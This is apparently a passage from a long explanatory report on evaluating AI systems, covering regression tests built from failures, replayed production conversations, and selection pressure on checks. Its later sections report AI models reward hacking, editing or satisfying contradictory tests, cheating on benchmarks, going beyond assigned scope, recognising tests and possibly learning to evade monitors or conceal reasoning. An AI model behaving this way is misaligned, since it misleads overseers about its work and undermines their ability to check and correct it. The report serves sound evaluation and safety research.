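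But the gold datasets and the rule for idle sessions are much easier to think of after reading the postmortem. Metamorphic testing needs a little less foresight. An engineer could run the same conversation with and without a long pause and compare the histories several turns later, without predicting what would go wrong.

After the dropped-token bug of December 2024, Anthropic could have written a test to check that the most probable token is always kept. If engineers had run it with many combinations of model and workload, it might have failed as soon as they removed the workaround. A test of only the original case might have passed. OpenAI also had an early sign in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Those people's conversations with ChatGPT could have supplied test cases a month before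 the update.

Whatever tools they had, people would still have had to decide what to do about the reasoning effort and the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Even with a release gate, a person has to choose the passing score and decide whether a tester's unease should count against a release.

### Testing on real conversations

All the gold datasets in the table depend on somebody anticipating the right cases. OpenAI has tried to avoid this by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use.

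They compared this with OpenAI's existing set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is similar to a set of tests built from past failures. In 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour in live use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the old prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as well as tossing a coin. The replayed conversations predicted it correctly in 12. The sample is small and the developers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that prompts chosen for past failures are a poor guide to ordinary use.

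The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one, so even tests built from real conversations can mislead if the software around the model differs.

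Tests also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the method couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. Users find such failures partly because so many people use the product in so many ways.

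Finding failures also depends on somebody paying attention. One user quoted by InfoQ points out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. The company with the invoice system can't count on complaints either, since overpaid suppliers have little reason to make them.

### Failures that nobody published

Postmortems are a biased sample of failures. In these three, companies describe their own mistakes after the public had already noticed them. Readers can't use them to estimate how often checks succeed, because a company whose checks had stopped 97 of 100 bad changes could publish the same three accounts as one whose checks had stopped none.

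Accounts of faults caught before release are rarer, and sometimes people found those faults too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Employees noticed it as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, although earlier models had already shown the habit in public.

Complaints don't always lead to a clear cause, either. In October 2025, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's Codex team had investigated claims that the product was steadily getting worse. The team found several small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault. Fitch, a user, wrote in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the investigation missed another fault, which had entered the product on 1 October and appeared only in the released version. He reported it on 8 January with its cause and a way to reproduce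 it, and OpenAI fixed it the next day.

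## How is a failure turned into a lasting test?

Fitch's bug report was useful to OpenAI because it gave a cause and a way to reproduce the fault. A team needs both to turn a failure into a test that it can run for years. The full procedure is:

1. save the input, the context, the versions of everything involved and the results that other systems returned
2. reproduce the failure, and record how often it happens over repeated runs
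3. find the cause
4. cut the case down to what the failure needs
5. write down the rule that the system broke
6. write a grader for that rule
7. confirm that the test fails on the old version and passes on the new one
8. add variants
9. give the test an owner and a review date

### From the credit note to a test

Suppose the company noticed a week later that it had paid Marlow Paper £360.00 instead of deducting it. By then somebody may have edited the supplier list or reworded the AI system's instructions, and the provider may have updated the model. To recreate the failure, the team needs the credit note exactly as it arrived, along with that day's instructions, schema, model version, settings and lookup results. Nobody knows in advance which documents will fail, so the system has to log all of this for every document.

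An agent's run is harder to recreate, because it can depend on hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues replayed OpenAI employees' sessions with a coding agent, but only those for which they had the full state of the code, including files not yet added to the project's history. Anthropic advises starting every run from a clean environment. Otherwise leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail for the same reason, and the team may count them as separate failures.

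The team runs the old version on the credit note 20 times, and it enters positive amounts every time. Engineers then change one thing at a time until the result changes. For example, the instructions might begin "You will receive a supplier's invoice" and never mention credit notes. If the amounts come out negative after an engineer adds a sentence about credit notes, the wording was at least part of the cause.

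The scan has three pages, two of which contain only terms of sale. If the old version still fails without those pages, the team can leave them out, which makes the test faster to run and easier to understand. It should also keep the full scan, in case a later version fails only on the longer document.

The rule should come from accounting, whatever the repaired system happens to do: a document that reduces what the company owes must reduce the balance. The obvious grader checks for a total of −360.00. But if an engineer later adds a "document type" field and keeps all amounts positive, that grader will reject correct records. A grader that sets the opening balance to £900.00 and checks that it ends at £540.00 works with either design. The finished test might look like this:

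```yaml
id: credit-note-001
origin: wrong payment to Marlow Paper, March
input: marlow_credit_note_page_1.pdf
start:
  supplier_list: copy from the day of the failure
  owed_to_marlow: 900.00
rule: A document that reduces what we owe must reduce the balance.
pass_if:
  owed_to_marlow: 540.00
runs: 2
owner: accounts payable
review: September
```

A test built from a past failure should fail on the old version of the work and pass on the repaired one, as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests do. If the old version passes, the test hasn't reproduced the failure. Somebody should also read the result to check why the old version failed, because a missing file would make it fail too.

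### One document or a whole class

A system could pass this test by treating amounts as negative only when Marlow Paper sends a document headed "Credit note". After the March repairs, the company's system might well pass it, even though it still gets 40 of 100 randomly chosen credit notes wrong.

To test the whole class, the team varies whatever might affect the result. Three suppliers, three languages and four layouts give 36 credit notes. The most useful variants make a shortcut fail. A German supplier may use the heading "Gutschrift", so a search for the word "credit" finds nothing. Some suppliers already print the amounts with minus signs, and a system that reverses every sign would turn −£360.00 back into a payment. Engineers should see only some of the variants while they work on the repair. If they see all 36, they may describe those particular documents in the instructions.

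Even 36 variants cover only the differences that somebody thought of. They help engineers find what causes the system to make errors, but the team still needs the separate random sample of credit notes in its gold dataset to measure how often it makes them.

The failure also suggests a new validator. Marlow's credit note quotes the number of the order it partly refunds. Suppose that order was for £900.00 and Marlow had already billed all of it. Recording the credit note as an invoice brings the total billed to £1,260.00, so a rule that no order may be billed for more than its value would stop the payment. The rule doesn't depend on the document's language or layout, and it would also stop a duplicate invoice. But it would miss the same mistake on a £2,000.00 order that Marlow had only half billed, and it would reject a valid invoice that adds a delivery charge. The team can measure both kinds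 of error on the gold dataset before switching the rule on.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

Marlow's credit note was an easy case because the old version failed on it in all 20 runs. From that, the team can be 95% confident that the old version would succeed less than 14% of the time. If the new version were no better, it would have less than a 2% chance of two clean runs in a row, so two are enough for this test.

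Suppose the repaired system fails on a different credit note in only 20% of runs. An engineer changes the instructions again and the next run is clean, but that would have happened 80% of the time without the change. If the change had no effect, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be 0.8^n, which first drops below 5% at 14 runs (0.8^14 ≈ 0.044). So the team needs 14 clean runs in a row to be about 95% confident that the failure rate is no longer 20%.

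| Old failure rate | Clean runs needed | Chance that a repair which only halves the rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 24% |
| 20% | 14 | 23% |
| 5% | 59 | 22% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% |

Clean runs are evidence against the old failure rate but can't establish that the fault has gone, as the last column shows. The old rate is also an estimate. If the team saw 4 failures in 20 runs, the Wilson interval goes from about 8% to 42%, and ruling out a rate of 8% would take 36 clean runs. Those 20 runs shouldn't include the failure that first drew attention to the document, since that failure is the reason the team is rerunning it. The runs must also be independent. If the software saves its first answer and returns it 13 more times, the team has done only one run.

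Once the test joins the permanent suite, requiring 14 clean runs after every change can block harmless changes. If the team accepts a 1% failure rate in the repaired system, the test will block about 13% of them. Allowing at most one failure in 30 runs works better. A system with a 1% failure rate would pass about 96% of the time, and one that had gone back to 20% would pass about 1% of the time.

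If 30 runs cost too much, the team can run the test three times per change. If the 20% failure returned, the team would then have about a 50% chance of catching it straight away and about a 96% chance of catching it within five changes. That delay may be acceptable if the failure is an awkward phrase in a letter, but less so if it is a wrong payment.

### Tests that protect a fault

Writing tests takes time, so many programmers now ask a language model to do it. But the model may write a test that requires whatever the code currently does, even if the code is wrong. Suppose the company's ledger software adds credit notes to the balance instead of subtracting them. The model reads the code, calculates that a balance of £900.00 and a credit note for £360.00 give £1,260.00, and writes a test that requires that total. The test passes until somebody corrects the software, and then it fails, which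 makes the correction look like a mistake.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 real code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and planted 60,780 small faults in the changed code, for example by reversing a comparison. They kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some other test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had it write a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to revise the test. This produced 16,416 tests, each for a different fault, and they ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

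| | Passes on the correct code | Fails on the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty code** | Weak: 41.4% to 69.5% | Fault-enforcing: 8.4% to 16.9% |
| **Fails on the faulty code** | Fault-revealing: 2.4% to 4.8% | Invalid: 15.9% to 37.0% |

The ranges cover the three projects, and the percentages are shares of the 16,416 tests, not of all the planted faults. In every project, fault-enforcing tests were at least 3.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the model wrote a test that passed only if the call produced that error.

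Part of the reason is the oracle problem, since the model has little besides the code to work from. Most tools make things worse by keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code, and revising or discarding the rest. A test that would reveal a fault in that code fails by definition, so it never reaches the suite. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to examine them, but an ordinary tool would have thrown away all the ones that revealed faults.

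Tests that enforce a fault also last. Charoosaei and colleagues followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test through up to 49 later code changes. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others left the analysis because somebody had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests ever began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

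These faults were artificial, some were unrealistic, and the experiment used only one small model. The estimate for SciPy is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.4% to 26.2%. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that stronger models would have the same problem, because it comes from how the tools work, but they didn't test any.

The procedure for the credit note partly protects against this, because its seventh step requires the test to *fail* on the faulty version, and a test that enforces the original fault would pass. But a test that meets this requirement can still enforce a different fault. Suppose an engineer saves time by copying the repaired system's whole record into the test as the right answer. The amounts are now correctly negative, but the repaired system has entered the wrong due date. The test fails on the old version, passes on the new one and requires the wrong date from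 then on. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend checking expected values against a specification or a description of the change. Here, a clerk should read the due date off the credit note.

### Do converted failures come back less often?

The claim that tests built from past failures prevent regressions is based on statements by vendors and practitioners. Anthropic writes that "test cases prevent regressions", and *AI Evals*, whose authors sell a course on the subject, compares such tests to unit tests that catch problems when they return. Neither gives figures on how often failures recur with and without a test.

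There is better evidence that new versions can bring failures back. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared the code written by older and newer language models. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than its predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports, the lines that load other code a program needs. Further training on other programming languages increased syntax errors in Python by up to 12%. These models are old now, but a company still can't assume that a newer model will get everything right that the previous one did.

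If a test reliably fails when a fault returns, and a failed test blocks the release, that fault can't reach customers unnoticed on that document. The test's value depends on how often faults return in exactly the same form and how often they return in a form the test misses. Comparing failures that have tests with failures that don't isn't enough to measure this, because teams probably write tests for the faults they most expect to see again, and they notice more recurrences when they have a test. A better measure would be to choose at random which failures get a test at first, then count the recurrences that reach customers. However, few companies would be willing to leave half of their serious failures without a test.

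### Test cases from ordinary use

Users notice and report some kinds of failure more than others, so a test suite built from reported failures gradually fills up with those kinds. *AI Evals* recommends that teams regularly review at least 100 fresh records of the system's work, typically every two to four weeks, and include some random ones in every batch. OpenAI's simulated deployments apply the same idea on a much larger scale by replaying real ChatGPT conversations with a new model.

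In December 2025, OpenAI published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a post by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. It describes evaluations built from production conversations (those between real users and a live product). The study that Williams and colleagues published in June 2026 uses a refined version of the post's categories of misbehaviour and reports results on both aims in the post's title.

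*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises a test as a test. It may then behave differently than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the cases in each group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it identified the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

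The evidence is thinner for the second aim, anticipating new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Tests built from past failures couldn't have done this, because there was no past failure to build one from. But Williams and colleagues ran the audit after the fact, and it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

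Replaying an agent's work is harder, since an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For the coding agent, another language model therefore simulated the tools' responses. It could draw on the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A further model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that one model couldn't tell the difference after the researchers had spent eight rounds tuning both the simulation and the model that judged it.

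The invoice company can do something similar with little effort. Before it installs a new model, it can replay last month's 1,000 documents with payments switched off and compare the new records with the old ones. If 30 records differ, a clerk has 30 documents to read instead of 1,000. The clerk should also read a random sample of the matching records, in case both models made the same mistake.

### When the real data can't be kept

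The best test case is the real document, but it may contain bank details, medical information or a customer's private conversation. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and requests sent by software that connects directly to the models. A company that sends scanned invoices straight to an OpenAI model would therefore not appear in the data, and the study's error rates might not apply to it.

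Privacy also limits who can check a developer's results. OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues tested a possible substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. An outsider could use WildChat to estimate roughly which problems are common, but not to verify a claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

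For teams that can't freely keep real cases, *AI Evals* suggests first looking for customers who agree to share some, and then working with experts who already have permission to see them. Failing that, the team can edit out the private details or, as a last resort, invent cases.

Removing private details from a failed case can also remove what caused the failure. If the company replaces "Marlow Paper" with "Supplier A" in the credit note, the old version of the system will probably still enter positive amounts. But if the system failed by confusing Marlow Paper with Marlow Packaging, the new name removes the cause and the test will always pass. The team can check this by running the edited case on the old version, which should fail about as often as it did on the original. If it doesn't, the team could try another pair of similar names, such as Harlow Paper and Harlow Packaging.

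### Keeping, changing and retiring tests

A regression suite grows whenever someone adds a test built from a failure. Anthropic also recommends that tests of new abilities "graduate" to the suite once the system passes nearly all of them. A suite of 200 tests, each run 14 times, would require 2,800 runs for every change to the instructions.

*AI Evals* treats a test that keeps passing as a sign that it has become less useful, and advises teams to run it less often or retire it. It would retire tests that use an LLM judge sooner than cheap code-based ones. This makes sense for tests meant to guide improvement, but a regression test is supposed to keep passing. Two years of passes may mean that the fault can't return, or only that nobody has yet made the change that would bring it back. The test may also have stopped working, for instance because an engineer renamed a field and the grader now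 compares two empty values.

The team can check the last possibility by putting the fault back. At each review, the owner removes the sentence about credit notes from a copy of the instructions and runs the test. If the test fails, it can still detect the fault. If it passes, either the grader is broken or the current model handles credit notes correctly without being told. The owner can find out which by giving the grader a record known to be wrong.

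After that, the decision depends on what the test costs and how much harm the fault could do. The company should keep the credit note test because it needs only two runs and a simple comparison, and a return of the fault would cost real money. It might run an expensive test of a letter's tone only when it changes models. It should retire a test when the thing it checks no longer exists, such as a layout that a supplier has abandoned, and rewrite it when the rule changes. The test's owner has to know about these changes, so accounts payable owns the credit note test. Anthropic found that a similar division of work suited its own tests best, in which a dedicated team maintains the shared software while product teams and subject experts write most of the cases.

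Some failures don't need a lasting test. *AI Evals* points out that many are simple bugs or gaps in the instructions, which a team can fix directly. It also warns that an LLM judge needs weekly upkeep, so one is worth building only for problems that persist after the obvious fixes.

In other cases a rule, such as a validator or a limit in the payment software, works better than a test on saved documents because it also covers kinds of document that nobody has seen before. If the company most fears paying a supplier more than it is owed, the software can refuse any payment that exceeds the balance on the supplier's latest statement. This would stop overpayments caused by misread totals and duplicate invoices as well as credit notes, even if the AI system kept making those mistakes. The rule needs its own test, in which the team submits a payment one penny over the balance and confirms that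 the software refuses it.

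## What happens when an AI system is trained or selected to pass the checks?

Suppose the company also uses its AI system to write letters disputing suppliers' charges, and an LLM judge scores each letter out of 100. Half the letters are good. Good letters score 50 on average and bad ones 30, so the judge's scores agree fairly well with the clerks' opinions. But the bad letters' scores vary twice as much (a standard deviation of 20, against 10), because some of them invent contract clauses that make the argument sound very strong. If both groups follow a bell curve, the high scores look like this:

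| Score | Share of good letters | Share of bad letters |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 50% | 16% |
| Above 70 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Above 80 | 0.13% | 0.62% |

If the system writes five letters and the company sends the one with the highest score, that letter will be good about three times in four. If the system writes 1,000, about three bad letters and, on average, fewer than one good letter will score above 80, so the winner is probably bad. The same judge was a fair guide to ordinary letters, but with 1,000 to choose from, the company is using it to pick out extraordinary ones.

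This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A check's scores match quality on the outputs people used to calibrate it. Selecting for high scores also favours bad outputs that score well, and harder selection finds more of them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Taking more samples can keep improving the result, but it can also make it worse if the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

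Selection for passing the checks can come from people who adjust a system's instructions, software that retries until an output passes, or a developer who trains the model on the checks' results.

### Tuning the instructions on the gold dataset

An engineer tries 20 versions of the invoice system's instructions on the clerks' 400 invoices and keeps the best. Suppose all 20 have a true pass rate of 90%, and any two of them pass or fail differently on 10% of the invoices. The best will still score about 92% by chance, so the engineer will report a gain of two percentage points that doesn't exist.

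Reading the failures makes the problem worse. If the system misses the due date on three Marlow invoices, the engineer might add the instruction "Marlow prints the due date in the footer". All three cases now pass, but the instruction doesn't help with other suppliers that print it there. Nobody has cheated and each change looked sensible, but the system has *overfitted* to the gold dataset, which means it has improved more on those cases than on the work they represent.

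### Sampling until something passes

Now suppose the software keeps asking the system for a record of the same document until one passes a check. The check passes every right record and 5% of wrong ones. If p is the share of attempts that are right and a is the false-accept rate, the Bayes calculation for a single check gives

P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − p)a / [p + (1 − p)a]

When the system is right 20% of the time, 0.04 / 0.24, or 17%, of first accepted records are wrong. When it is right 1% of the time, the share is 0.0495 / 0.0595, or 83%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so as long as attempts are independent, a record that first passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

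More attempts increase the number of documents with an accepted record. At a success rate of 1%, about 6 documents in 100 have an accepted record after one attempt, and about 95 have one after 50 attempts. Of those 95 records, 16 are right and 79 are wrong, so anyone who looked only at the pass rate would wrongly conclude that the system had become excellent.

Real documents also differ in difficulty. Say half are clean scans, which the system gets right 80% of the time, and half are handwritten, which it gets right 1% of the time. After one attempt each, 7% of the accepted records are wrong. If the software retries until every document has an accepted record, 42% are wrong. The error rate rises because the clean scans pass early and most of the later passes come from handwritten documents, even though the odds for each document are the same on every attempt.

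In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked programs written by language models with the short test suites of two coding benchmarks, then measured their correctness with much longer suites. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short suite and failed the long one. For some pairs of models, the weaker model's programs that passed the short suite were correct less often than the stronger model's single, unchecked attempts, so the weaker model could not catch up however many attempts it was given.

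They also considered the harm done by wrong programs. If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a right one, the best policy for each of four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. In the invoice example, with a 20% success rate, retrying stops being worthwhile once the harm from a wrong record is more than five times the benefit of a right one. With a 1% success rate, it stops being worthwhile once the harm is more than one fifth of the benefit.

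The models in that study are now old, and much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong work. It does not apply to a mathematical proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, so a system can retry against it indefinitely. For other checks, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) suggests measuring a verifier's errors before deciding how much to rely on it.

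In a later study, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), experts checked maths solutions that an automatic verifier had passed. They rejected 28% of the solutions when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. One LLM judge put the last figure at 24% and another at 13%, so a team using either judge to measure its verifier's errors would have greatly underestimated them.

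Coding agents put more pressure on the checks than plain resampling does, because they can see which tests failed and change the program accordingly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, but the researchers withheld tests that combined the same features. On one task, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and this program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software, which had only the visible test scores, chose the second program.

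Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap "reward hacking". That goes too far, because the hidden tests are also harder, and an honest but limited programmer might do worse on them too. Whatever the cause, the visible pass rate greatly overstated how well the software worked.

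### Training with the check as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from a check, the developer is selecting for attempts that pass, as in resampling, but here the selection changes the model itself, so it also affects the model's later work.

The system that is right 20% of the time also produces 4% of records that are wrong but pass the check, and the remaining 76% fail. Suppose training increases the correct records and the wrong ones that pass by the same factor, until nothing fails. The system is then right 83% of the time. But the 17% of its records that are wrong all pass the check, so the false-accept rate has risen from 5% to 100%. The check was useful during training, but it can't find any of the errors that remain. If fooling the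 check is easier to learn than reading invoices, the system will be right less than 83% of the time.

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to tools exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues cite its finding that reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.9%, the higher figure being for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero, although Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, so the outcome must depend on how a developer uses it.

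Developers can also use checks to choose the examples a model learns from. Rao and colleagues compared choosing from 2 attempts per problem with choosing from 16. For Llama-3.1-8B, 16 attempts produced three times as many examples, but the trained model's average score on five maths benchmarks was 20.7, compared with 21.7 for 2 attempts. They attribute the lower score to lucky guesses among the extra examples. The difference is small, and Rao and colleagues were promoting an alternative method.

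### How often do models pass tests without doing the task?

It is usually hard to tell whether a model has solved a task or only satisfied the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making the tests contradict the instructions. They changed one expected answer to a wrong one in the "one-off" version, and added a second test that required a different answer from the first in the "conflicting" version. They told the models to follow the written instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. A model that did so would score zero, so every pass meant that a model had violated the instructions.

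On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting versions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 passed 49%. On 103 short, self-contained problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

These rates describe what models do when honest work can't succeed, so they aren't estimates of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. Some passes may also have a more innocent explanation. Many real benchmarks contain tests that require things the task description never mentions, and a model that has encountered enough of them may treat the test as a better guide than the description to what people want, though it would still have disobeyed an explicit instruction.

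Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on tests. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, runs a benchmark called CheatBench, which tracks shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives results from a separate 25-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan, with rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on one test and 4.1% on the other, so a single figure shouldn't be read as a model's general tendency to cheat. But both tests found large differences between developers, which suggests that high rates are avoidable.

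Cheating can also make a capability impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on what to do with those attempts:

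| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, so there were few long tasks to begin with. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It used evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark results and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

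### Do the remedies work?

**Hidden and refreshed cases.** When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the rate of violations fell almost to zero. Part of that drop was inevitable, since a model can't set out to satisfy a test it has never seen. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the agents lost useful feedback. Read-only access to the tests restored those scores. It also worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited the tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

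A hidden set becomes less reliable when people keep using it to make decisions. Suppose the company keeps 400 unseen invoices for its release gate, and the gate wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time. A team that repeatedly submits bad versions has about a 51% chance of getting one through within 14 tries (1 − 0.95^14). Repeated submission is a form of resampling, with the release gate as the check. The company can limit the number of tries or draw new invoices after every few.

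Fresh cases also reveal past overfitting. If the tuned system gets 95% of the familiar invoices right but only 89% of 400 new ones, the gap is too large to be chance. The new invoices might be harder, which the company can check by running a version from before the tuning on both sets. If that version does equally well on both, overfitting is the likely explanation.

**Training and release need separate checks.** A release check helps only if it can catch mistakes that the training check misses. The checks on OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o didn't meet this condition, because thumbs-up ratings helped both to train the update and to approve it. In the compiler task, the hidden tests would immediately have exposed the program that looked up stored answers. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the same tests to select the programs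 and to measure them.

A stronger test, with a lower false-accept rate, can still accept many wrong records when the system is usually wrong. For the system with a 1% success rate, cutting the false-accept rate from 5% to 1% still leaves half the accepted records wrong. The false-accept rate would have to fall to about 0.2% to reduce that share to 17%, the figure for the better system.

Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. They suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but hasn't been told what matters, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

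**Reading transcripts.** Anthropic doesn't take an evaluation score at face value until someone has looked into the details and read some transcripts. People can't read them all, so Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models could catch violations in them. The models caught 86–89% of violations on the short problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some violations they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions. Newer models may be better both at monitoring and at writing such excuses.

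**Clearer instructions and an option to stop** take little effort to add, and some reduced violations sharply. On the short conflicting tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain when a test was wrong reduced its violation rate from over 85% to 1%, though o3's rate was still 33%. On the larger tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Also letting the models end the task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing the invoice system to return null for an illegible total gives it a similar option.

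### What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

All of these measurements apply to real work only if a model behaves the same way there as it does in a test. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the conventional tests that Williams and colleagues showed it. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but in the worst case it would behave perfectly whenever it recognised one. If such a model recognised 98.9% of tests, a fault that occurs in 10% of real use would appear in about 0.1% of tests. By the rule of three, 300 clean cases would normally put the failure rate below 1%. For this model, they would only put the failure rate in real use below about 91%.

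If a developer penalises misbehaviour that a monitor detects, the model can earn the same reward by behaving well or by avoiding detection, so training can unintentionally teach it to evade the monitor. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that this problem was mainly theoretical until recently. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would encourage the model to conceal its intentions. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model could have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks outsiders can't determine whether this has happened by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

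noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an OpenAI test of whether models go beyond their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48.2% of cases. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or to recognise this kind of test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training, which matters because a model can't have practised on those.

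Replayed conversations reduce this problem, since GPT-5.2 rarely identified them as tests. The invoice company's replay of last month's documents should have the same advantage, as long as nothing in the instructions or the ledger software indicates that the payments aren't real.

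## Does work that passes every check turn out to be acceptable?

The most direct way to find out whether work that passes every check is acceptable is to give it to the people who would have to use it. For open-source software, these are the maintainers, the programmers who look after a project and decide which changes to merge.

### Code that passed its tests

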